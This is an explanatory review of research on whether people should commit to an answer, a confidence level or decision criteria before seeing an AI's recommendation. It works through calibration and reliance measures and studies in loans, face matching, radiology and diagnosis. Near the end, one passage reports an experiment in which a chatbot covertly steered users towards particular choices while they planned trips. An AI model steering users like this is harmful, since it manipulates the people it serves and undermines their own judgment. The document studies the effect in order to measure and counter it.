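# Stating Confidence or Decision Criteria Before Consulting an AI: Effects on Calibration and Reliance

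## How the experiments work and what they measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this arrangement with loan applications, medical images, predictions of re-offending and many everyday tasks, and have repeatedly found that people accept some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones. In several proposed remedies, the person commits to an answer, a level of confidence, or decision criteria before seeing the recommendation. Whether this helps depends a good deal on which outcomes the experimenters measure.

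Suppose a participant reads a short profile of a stranger (age, schooling, occupation, weekly working hours) and has to predict whether the stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. Ma and colleagues use this task in their experiments on training confidence. The participant answers yes and puts the chance of being right at 70%. The AI then predicts no, and the participant can keep the original answer or change it.

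Whether the participant should switch depends on how well founded the 70% confidence is and how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and its mistakes are independent of the participant's. Before the advice, the odds in favour of yes are 7 to 3. The AI is four times as likely to answer no when no is true as when yes is true, so its answer of no lowers the odds to 7 to 12, a 37% chance of yes. The participant should switch. If they had a well-founded confidence of 90%, yes would still have a 69% chance after the advice, and they should keep their answer. The break-even point is 80%, the AI's own accuracy. A participant whose confidence is 20 points too high will therefore keep answers they should give up, even if they reason correctly from that confidence.

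### The answer-first procedure

In the answer-first procedure, the person gives an initial answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The alternative is concurrent advice, where the person sees the AI's recommendation alongside the case from the start.

The practice of having people answer before they see advice predates AI advice. It comes from psychological research on human advisers, particularly the judge-advisor system that Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, has to make a judgment and receives advice from another, the adviser, who has no say in the outcome. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* describes the adviser as typically someone the judge never meets. In the version that Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*,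 the judge gives a numerical estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and may then revise. In 111 of their 129 samples, judge and adviser interacted through a computer, so replacing the adviser with an AI changed the set-up less than one might expect.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the adviser's influence with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

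The weight a judge gives to advice is the fraction of the distance from the judge's first estimate to the adviser's that the judge moves. A judge who first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 500 km and settles on 430 km has moved 30 of the 100 km, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it outright. Across 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.39. If judge and adviser are about equally good and make independent errors, a weight of 0.5 is better because averaging cancels part of the error, so people generally give their own estimates too much weight. The description of the adviser mattered most. Judges moved 48% of the way when it suggested high-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low-quality advice.

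The measure has two weaknesses. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. And an average of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice or from three people in ten copying it and seven ignoring it, a point that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits to Soll and Larrick.

Most experiments with AI advice ask people to choose between fixed options, so they can't move partway toward the AI's answer. The nearest equivalent to the weight of advice is therefore the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

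### What a person commits to

The participant in the income example committed to both an answer (yes) and a confidence level (70%). Many experiments collect an initial answer without a confidence rating, and it is also possible to collect the rating only after the final answer. When an experiment collects both before the advice and participants then do better than a control group, the improvement could come from answering or from rating confidence. Separating these effects requires another group that answers without rating, as in the experiments on whether confidence ratings alter decisions.

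Decision criteria are a different kind of commitment, one that covers every case of the same type. Before seeing the AI's prediction, and perhaps before seeing any profile, a participant might say that schooling and working hours should count most and age should count little, or that nobody working under 20 hours a week should get a yes. The answer to a particular case stays open until the participant applies the criteria, and they can compare the criteria with the AI's reasons as well as its answer.

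Asking people to state their confidence as a percentage does not train them to do it accurately. They need feedback on how often they were right when they said, for example, 70% to learn that. A study that provides this feedback tests the combined effect of the feedback and the rating.

### How good is the stated confidence?

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. A well-calibrated person is right on about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

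A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps so that fuller bins count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. If someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% and gets six right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so we can't tell from the ECE alone whether the person is overconfident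 or underconfident.

Twenty answers are also too few to measure one person's ECE precisely. Suppose a participant gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and each answer has exactly the stated chance of being correct. This participant is perfectly calibrated, but luck alone would produce an ECE of about 0.095 on average. An ECE of 0.10 from one participant is therefore hardly evidence of miscalibration. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, provided that everyone answered the same number of questions and the researchers used the same bins.

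One measure of discrimination is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5, and confidence that is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones scores 1. The person with the ECE of 0.10, who got 13 answers right and 7 wrong, scores 0.55, barely above chance.

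Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Someone who states 65% confidence for all twenty answers and gets 13 right has an ECE of zero and a discrimination of 0.5. Their confidence matches their accuracy but doesn't help them choose which answers to give up. If they were working with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would have reason to switch to its answer at every disagreement. Someone else might state 100% on the 13 right answers and 90% on the 7 wrong ones, which gives perfect discrimination but an ECE of 0.315. A study that reports only ECE can miss either pattern.

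### Measuring reliance in 100 cases

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers measure both with more than one formula, and the choice of formula can reverse a conclusion.

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 two-option cases. Both are right in 58, only the person in 12, only the AI in 22, and neither in 8. The person alone therefore scores 70% and the AI 80%. With only two options, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they disagree only in the 34 cases where exactly one is right. The person never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it. When they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and in 3 of the 12 where only the person is right, keeping the correct answer in the other 9. The person's final accuracy is 58 +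 11 + 9 = 78%, which is higher than working alone and slightly lower than always following the AI.

A broad formula for over-reliance counts every wrong final answer among the 20 cases with wrong advice. There are 11 (55%), made up of 3 harmful switches and 8 cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. A strict formula counts only the harmful switches, as a share of the 12 cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, which gives 25%. Under-reliance can also be measured both ways. The broad formula counts wrong final answers among the cases with right advice (11 of 80, or 14%), and the strict formula counts failures to switch among the cases where switching would have helped (11 of 22, or 50%).

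For the same 100 decisions, this person's main fault is credulity under the broad formulas and stubbornness under the strict ones. A designer who read only the broad pair would try to make people more sceptical, while one who read only the strict pair would try to make them more willing to switch.

The eight cases in which the initial answer and the AI's advice were both wrong account for much of the gap in over-reliance, and studies differ on how to count them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Ten studies counted the both-wrong cases as over-reliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten took a view that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and left those cases out, and the other two put them in a separate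 category. The argument for leaving them out is that when the initial answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Schemmer and colleagues' own measures count correct decisions where the strict measures count errors. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right (here 50%). Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong (here 75%). Ideally both would be 100%. Raees and Papangelis also give a version of over-reliance and under-reliance that divides by all initial disagreements, which yields different percentages.

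| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example | Needs an initial answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final answers, out of all cases | 78 of 100 = 78% | no |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 80 of 100 = 80% | no |
| Over-reliance, broad | wrong final answers, out of cases with wrong advice | 11 of 20 = 55% | no |
| Over-reliance, strict | harmful switches, out of cases where only the person was right | 3 of 12 = 25% | yes |
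| Over-reliance, per disagreement | harmful switches, out of all initial disagreements | 3 of 34 = 9% | yes |
| Under-reliance, broad | wrong final answers, out of cases with right advice | 11 of 80 = 14% | no |
| Under-reliance, strict | failures to switch, out of cases where only the AI was right | 11 of 22 = 50% | yes |
| Under-reliance, per disagreement | failures to switch, out of all initial disagreements | 11 of 34 = 32% | yes |
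| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 14 of 34 = 41% | yes |
| Accuracy after disagreement | right final answers, out of all initial disagreements | 20 of 34 = 59% | yes |

Agreement is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. The person ends up agreeing with the AI in 80 cases, but in 66 of them they had chosen the same answer before seeing its advice.

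These percentages don't measure how much accuracy people lose through their mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own (the 41% above). It then separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In the example, a person who could tell which side was right in every disagreement would score 92%. The actual person followed the AI in 14 disagreements. If the AI alone had been right in all 14, the person would have scored 58 + 14 + 12 = 84%. So of the 14 points between 92% and the actual 78%, eight come from switching too rarely and six from switching in the wrong cases. Hardly anyone could reach 92%, because people can seldom tell who is right in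 real cases.

Separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change how a result is interpreted. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations of the AI's advice brought no improvement on law-school admission questions, and they suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which they call "discrimination loss". Here "discrimination" refers to telling good advice from bad, not to the discrimination of a person's confidence.

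### The initial answer changes what it measures

Studies that use the strict measures, marked "yes" in the table's last column, have to ask participants for an initial answer. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis, 20 did so. Four showed the advice at the same time as the task, and two of those also used a multi-step procedure.

But asking for an initial answer also makes people examine the case unaided, probably for longer than they otherwise would, and gives them a position to defend. Yaniv (2012) raised this question for human advice, where a prior opinion might help people by adding information or hamper their use of what others tell them. A loan officer who sees the AI's recommendation as soon as they open a file never takes this step, so a strict over-reliance of 25% measured in people who answered first may poorly predict the loan officer's over-reliance.

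Researchers can measure the effect of answering first by randomly assigning people either to answer before seeing the AI's advice or to see the advice alongside the question (concurrent advice). They can compare the groups only on their final answers. If the answer-first group gets 78% right and the concurrent group 74%, answering first raised accuracy by four percentage points. But the strict measures of reliance require an initial answer, so they can't be calculated for the concurrent group. When someone in that group gives the AI's wrong answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI led them to it or they would have reached it unaided. Adding a group that works without AI lets researchers estimate how people would have answered on average, but not how each person would have answered.

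Even equal accuracy in the two groups can be hard to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 with predictions of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues later calculated that the best attainable score differed between the two groups, which is a reason to reconsider the apparent similarity.

The AI can also influence people's initial answers as an experiment goes on. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people decide, before and after advice, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. After registering their plan, the researchers realised that repeated contact with the AI could shift people's initial answers in later trials, so they added the trial number to their analysis. If someone picks up the AI's bias towards dengue, their initial answers begin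 to match its advice, and the strict measures exclude those cases just when the influence is strongest.

The strict measures are also noisy for any one person. At the rates in the example, a participant who sees 20 cases will disagree with the AI in about seven and be right in two or three of those, so one lapse of attention can change their strict over-reliance by 30 to 50 percentage points.

### When is a wrong answer an error?

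All the reliance percentages are calculated by comparing the final answer with the truth. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) object in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a wrong answer is not necessarily a bad decision. For example, a person who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has made a good decision even if it doesn't rain.

In the 100 cases, a person can make the best use of the available information and still get the worst possible over-reliance score. If they know only that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time, they have no way to distinguish one disagreement from another, and their best policy is to follow the AI every time. This raises their accuracy by two points, to 80%, but their over-reliance is 100% under both the broad and the strict formula.

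Hullman and colleagues therefore say decisions can be called flawed only if the experimenters told participants enough for a perfect reasoner to work out the best choice. Participants must know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and enough about how the cases and the AI's predictions relate to the truth. In the income example, the advice to switch rested on the AI's 80% accuracy. A participant who never learned that figure and guessed 60% would be right, given that guess, to keep their answer of yes.

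They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The condition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Seven of these gave participants enough information in every experimental condition, and three more did so in some. Twenty-five did not do so in any, and four described their instructions too sparsely to tell. Only seven of the 39 judged answers by the same rule they used to reward participants. The sample stops in 2021, so these counts do not show whether practice has improved since.

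Participants may bring knowledge of their own, since most adults have some idea of who earns more than $50,000. Hullman and colleagues argue that relying on this knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs about incomes happen to match the dataset. They suggest recording each person's own prediction before the advice and treating the final decision as a choice between the two predictions, as Guo and colleagues do. This is a good way to define the best decision, but it reintroduces the initial answer, which may itself affect the person who gives it.

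The objection does not undermine comparisons between randomly assigned groups, as Hullman and colleagues point out. If people who answer before seeing the advice end up more accurate than people who see it from the start, and chance is an unlikely explanation, then the procedure made the difference, even if no one had enough information to decide perfectly.

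## Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Suppose a loan officer opens a file and first sees that the AI recommends rejection. The applicant has a short credit history but a steady, well-paid job. The officer reads the file with rejection in mind, decides the credit history explains the recommendation, and gives the job little weight. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to start from a value one has been shown and adjust too little from it. Supporters of the answer-first procedure hope to prevent it by having the officer read the whole file and record an answer before seeing the recommendation.

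Recording an answer first also helps people notice when they disagree with the AI. An officer who has written "approve" and then sees "reject" knows that the file deserves a second look. If the officer had seen the recommendation from the start, they might never have found out that they would have approved the loan.

Not everything that looks like anchoring is a mistake. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, separates irrelevant anchors, where any influence on the answer is an error, from sensible starting points, such as the price of the three-bedroom house next door when someone is bidding for a four-bedroom one. An AI that is right 80% of the time is a sensible starting point, but the officer still has to work out which 20% of its answers are wrong.

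The officer's own answer can also become an anchor. After writing "approve", they may defend that choice or look for evidence that supports it. Yaniv argues that people who already hold an opinion weigh advice in a biased way. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the average weight of advice in several earlier studies at 0.2 to 0.3, lower than the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. Neither figure shows that answering first makes people give advice less weight, because both come only from people who answered first.

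So answering first could reduce over-reliance either by helping people sort good advice from bad or by making them reject more advice of every kind. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and people who see its advice from the start follow it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. They get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% right. If answering first lowers both rates by ten points, over-reliance falls from 50% to 40% (by the broad formula), but accuracy also falls, to 76%.

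Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so for each percentage-point drop in how often these people follow right advice, they would need a four-point drop in how often they follow wrong advice to break even. With an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, they would need a drop of more than twelve points. A fall in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence for the procedure unless the researchers also measured how often people followed right advice.

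### Estimates before and after human advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies that varied when people received human advice. Some participants made an estimate, received advice and revised. Others received the advice before forming an estimate. In all five studies, fewer estimates ended up close to the advice when participants saw it first, the opposite of what would happen if seeing advice first simply anchored people.

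Joaquin (2023) recounts their explanation in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*. Someone who is first told that two cities are 500 km apart asks whether the true distance is more or less. Once they decide on "more", they look for a higher figure and settle on, say, 560 km. People did this even when the advice was typical of what others estimate unaided, and they were more likely to do it if they had little confidence in the advice. The pattern appeared again in the third study, where participants reasoned aloud.

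The effect on accuracy is less clear. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, reports that people who answered first were more accurate because bad advice influenced them less and they didn't move their estimates away from good advice. But Joaquin reports that in the fourth study, which used a wide range of advice, accuracy was similar whether people answered first or saw the advice first. The size of the benefit may well depend on how much of the advice is typical, since moving away from a typical estimate usually reduces accuracy. The summary adds that people were more accurate with advice, in either order, than without it.

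In Joaquin's own experiment, for a master's thesis, participants made investment judgments with advice from an algorithm. In such judgments, people tend to revise their beliefs too little when new information arrives (conservatism bias). One group worked without advice, another saw the advice before deciding, and another decided, saw the advice and then revised. People who saw the advice before deciding were more accurate than those who worked without it. The group that answered first did not do significantly better than the group without advice, because its members stayed close to their initial estimates.

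The advice in this experiment was accurate, so participants had little bad advice to filter out. Their own estimates also consistently erred in the same direction. Combining estimates cancels random errors, but not a bias that affects every judgment a person makes. For someone with such a bias, a procedure that strengthens attachment to the first estimate is probably the wrong one.

### Laboratory experiments with AI advice

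Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, obtained a more favourable result. They asked 1,156 online workers to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each worker read 40 profiles and rated the risk for each from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The advice came from a statistical model of moderate quality. It rated a defendant who broke the terms as riskier than one who didn't about 66% of the time, and a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 71% of the time.

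Green and Chen randomly assigned the workers to six groups. One worked without the model, one saw its prediction beside the profile, and one made a prediction, saw the model's, and predicted again. For another group the form came already filled in with the model's prediction, which is about as far from answering first as a design can get. The remaining groups saw either explanations of the model's predictions or feedback on what had really happened. Every prediction earned a score:

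$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. A worker who predicted 30% for a borrower who repaid therefore scored 0.91.

The answer-first group scored best in both settings. But people in every group failed to adjust their reliance to how well the model was performing, and were poor at judging the accuracy of their own predictions.

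Predictions can improve even if sorting doesn't, because combining two partly independent numerical estimates can make the result more accurate. A worker who predicts 20% before seeing the model's 40% might settle on 30%, which draws on both estimates, while a worker who sees the 40% first might just copy it. Combining the estimates can help even if nobody knows which is better. This is a plausible explanation of Green and Chen's result. If it is right, much of the gain should disappear when the worker must either approve or reject, because there is no middle option.

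Some of the answer-first group's improvement may have come from considering each profile twice, since no group predicted twice without seeing the model's prediction. However, some participants said they had tried not to look at the model's prediction until they had reached their own conclusion. If people in the concurrent group did this, they were already following the answer-first procedure, and the measured difference is too small.

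Comparing how much the model influenced each group is even harder, because only the answer-first group made predictions before seeing the model's. For the others, Green and Chen had to substitute the average prediction of workers who never saw the model.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 participants make choices about nutrition with advice from an AI. They tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people think before they can accept advice. One design asked participants to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, the second made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two simpler displays of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

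People often cite this experiment as evidence that forcing functions work, but it can't show how well answering first works alone, because the published result combines all three designs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that this makes it hard to say what the on-request design did alone. Only one of the three designs required an initial answer, so a comparison across all of them has to use a broad formula for over-reliance.

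Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people high in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This is a problem for designers because the people least inclined to think hard without the extra step also benefit least from it.

### Face matching with a highly accurate AI

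Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

Two of the experiments let people choose what to see, without asking for an initial answer. In Experiment 1a, 80 participants could press a key to reveal the AI's answer. They did so for 27% of the face pairs, and then agreed with it more than when it appeared automatically. In Experiment 1b, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could ask for the model's similarity score for the two faces. They asked for 13% of the pairs, and then followed the AI less. Their suspicion was partly justified, since they asked more often when the AI was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%). But neither arrangement improved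 accuracy over showing everything at once.

In Experiment 2, 86 participants each judged 40 face pairs without advice, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 in a version of the answer-first procedure. In that version, they gave an answer and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then keep or change their answer. The order of the blocks varied, and each face pair appeared in every condition across participants.

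Final accuracy was 93.2% in the answer-first blocks and 92.3% with concurrent advice, which is not a significant difference. People did better in both conditions than without advice.

When advice appeared, people followed correct advice significantly less in the answer-first blocks than in the concurrent blocks. They also followed wrong advice less, but not significantly. Kokje and colleagues think this is because people who have already formed a judgment are sceptical of an AI that contradicts it. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. In the concurrent blocks, advice appeared with every pair, including many easy ones where anyone would have agreed with the AI. In the answer-first blocks, it appeared only with pairs where the person had just given the opposite answer, so agreement would be lower there even if answering first had no effect.

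Comparing final answers over all the pairs is fairer. The percentages Kokje and colleagues report are enough to work out the counts.

| Outcome | Concurrent advice | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 192 of 3,182 (6.0%) | 138 of 3,182 (4.3%) |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 73 of 258 (28.3%) | 97 of 258 (37.6%) |
| All wrong final answers | 265 of 3,440 (7.7%) | 235 of 3,440 (6.8%) |

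The broad formulas give lower under-reliance and higher over-reliance in the answer-first blocks. Kokje and colleagues conclude the reverse overall, that delaying advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The disagreement comes from the cases in which the person and the AI were both initially wrong. Of the 97 errors under wrong advice in the answer-first blocks, 31 were harmful switches. In the other 66, the person had already chosen the AI's wrong answer, so they saw no advice and had no prompt to reconsider. Kokje and colleagues count only the switches as over-reliance, which gives 0.9% of all decisions, against 2.1% for concurrent advice. But the concurrent figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Kokje and colleagues do note that the total is higher in the answer-first blocks when the other 66 errors are included.

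People in the answer-first blocks could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right (an under-reliance of 41% in the strict measures) and 16% of the cases where it was wrong (an over-reliance of 16%). The strict measures don't exist for the concurrent blocks, so they can't be used to test whether answering first gave people this ability. People's final answers agreed with the AI more often in the answer-first blocks than in the concurrent blocks, both when it was right (96% against 94%) and when it was wrong (38% against 28%). Experiment 2 therefore doesn't fit either of the expected outcomes, since answering first didn't make people better at judging advice or less likely to use it. If anything, they ended up with the AI's answer more often.

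The results for wrong advice come from only nine face pairs, three in each block of 40. The difference between the conditions depended significantly on whether the AI was right, so chance is not an obvious explanation, but another nine pairs could produce different results.

Participants who rejected wrong advice were more confident in their final answers than participants who made mistakes, but those who gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one were not.

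### Clinical decisions

Participants in online experiments have little experience of the task and little reason to care about it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) instead studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI to help them look for abnormalities in X-ray images. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, and others recorded a provisional reading first.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This is the clearest evidence that answering first can reduce the use of all advice without helping people tell good advice from bad. These radiologists also rated the advice as less useful and were less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The last finding undermines the argument from visible disagreement, because you would expect radiologists to be more inclined to ask a colleague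 after seeing the AI contradict a reading they had committed to. With 19 participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but it looks like the radiologists were defending their answers.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. The clinicians either saw a large language model's opinion at the start or gave their own assessment before seeing it. Average scores were 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that was not significant. The average was 75% with conventional reference tools, and the model alone scored 90%.

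This trial gives limited evidence about the effect of order because, whoever went first, the model then summarized where its assessment and the clinician's agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first therefore also had the disagreements pointed out to them, which is one of the two benefits expected from answering first. The similar scores might mean that order matters little, or that an explicit list of disagreements makes up for seeing the advice early. The model alone also scored higher than clinicians in either arrangement, so they had less to gain from resisting its advice.

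Forcing functions have failed in at least one clinical task. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) had 373 participants make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. They treat the three interventions together, so the result is evidence against cognitive forcing in general more than against answering first. As in the 2021 nutrition experiment, the people who most needed the help benefited least from it.

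Bias in an AI is hard to detect with any method that relies on the person's own judgment as a check. If the participants shared some of the AI's bias, their initial answers would often have matched its advice, and they would have seen no disagreement to make them doubt it. The 66 silent mistakes in the face-matching experiment arose in the same way.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment suggests that extra effort is not valuable in itself. They gave 150 people tasks such as planning a trip with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards particular choices. Without any protection, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two. There was no sign that the written response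 helped, though with about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that it did harm. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the results are evidence about forcing people to think, not about answering first in particular.

### Careless first answers and added time

An initial answer can only help if the person puts some work into it, and experimenters often pay participants according to their final answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a simple model of why this matters. A person earns a reward $\gamma$ for a right answer and pays a penalty $\beta$ for a wrong one. Working the answer out costs them effort worth $\lambda$, while accepting the AI's answer costs nothing. If the AI is right with probability $P_{\text{AI}}$ and the person with probability $P_{\text{H}}$, accepting is at least as good when

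$$P_{\text{AI}}\,\gamma - (1-P_{\text{AI}})\,\beta \;\ge\; P_{\text{H}}\,\gamma - (1-P_{\text{H}})\,\beta - \lambda$$

which simplifies to

$$P_{\text{AI}} \;\ge\; P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would give up a penny to avoid the work. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 90% of the time alone does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time. This is over-reliance by the usual measures, but it is sensible given the payments.

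The model suggests that people might give a careless initial answer if they are paid only for their final one. Someone who already intends to follow the AI gains nothing by thinking about the initial answer and may as well click at random, so asking for one wouldn't make them think. Holstein and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because it didn't ask anyone for an initial answer.

Random first answers also spoil the data. On two-option questions, they are right in about half the cases where the AI is wrong. A person who answers randomly and then always follows the AI switches away from all of those right answers, so their strict over-reliance is 100%, even though they never gave up an answer they had thought about.

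Holstein and colleagues tested whether paying for independent work would solve this problem. Their 180 participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label, then chose whether to accept it or work out the answer themselves. The control group earned 6 pence per right answer. With a flat bonus, people earned 3 pence per right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to work it out. With a targeted bonus, they earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 pence for working it out when the AI's confidence was low.

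Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted labels outright, from 51% in the control group to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. But many participants chose to "work out" the answer and then gave the label they had just seen, at a rate of 45% with the flat bonus and 17% in the control group. Some of this was honest agreement, but participants also said they did it for the money. Accuracy was 64.3% in the control group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one.

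The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on the photographs where people tend to beat the AI, from 50% to 57%. This looks more like sorting good advice from bad than most of what the answer-first experiments found. But it required identifying in advance where the AI was likely to fail and telling people through the bonus.

People could copy the label because they had seen it before doing the supposedly independent work. The answer-first procedure prevents this, so the natural remedy for careless initial answers is to pay for them at the same rate as final ones. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), on how to design payments for these experiments, suggests among other options a reward for correct final answers that follow an initial disagreement with the AI. If participants noticed this rule, someone who expected the AI to say yes could deliberately answer no and then switch to collect the reward.

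The other practical objection is that answering first takes time. In the photograph experiment, people with the targeted bonus finished an average of 23.6 photographs in five minutes, against 25.4 in the control group. Multiplying by the accuracies gives about 15.4 right answers against 16.3, so the bonus group was more accurate but got fewer photographs right. The extra work came from a bonus rather than an initial answer, but any organisation that makes people examine every case before they see advice faces the same trade-off. Kokje and colleagues suggest that concurrent advice may suit low-risk work where saving time matters more. Their own procedure limits the extra time, because people had to decide again only when they disagreed with the AI, in about 15% of cases.

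Fogliato and colleagues found that recording a provisional reading did not make the radiologists slower. One explanation is that professionals examine the whole image whether or not the AI's findings are beside it. If so, answering first takes them little extra time, but it also adds little unaided thinking. The procedure can most help people who would otherwise accept the advice at a glance, and it will take them longer.

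## How a person's stated confidence affects whether they follow the AI

Comparing a person's initial answer with the AI's shows whether they disagree. To judge which answer is more likely to be right, the person also needs to know how confident to be in each.

### When the more confident party should win

Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely before anyone looks at the case. The person picks one with confidence $p$, and the AI picks the other with confidence $q$. Suppose both are calibrated and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. The chance that the person is right and the AI wrong is $p(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse is $(1-p)q$. Once they disagree, one of the two must be true, so the odds that the person's answer is right are

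$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The numerator of the first fraction is larger than the denominator exactly when $p$ is larger than $q$. So when the person and the AI disagree, the person should keep their answer if they are more confident than the AI and switch if they are less confident.

If a person with a 70% chance of being right ($p$ = 0.70) disagrees with an AI that has a 90% chance ($q$ = 0.90), the odds that the person is right are 0.07 to 0.27, or about 21%, so they should switch. If the same person overstates their confidence as 0.95, they compute odds of 0.095 to 0.045, or about 68%, and keep an answer that is wrong nearly four times in five. Errors in the AI's confidence can also lead the person to choose the worse answer. If the AI displays 90% on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, a person whose 70% confidence is well founded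 has a 61% chance of being right when the two disagree, but switches because of the displayed number.

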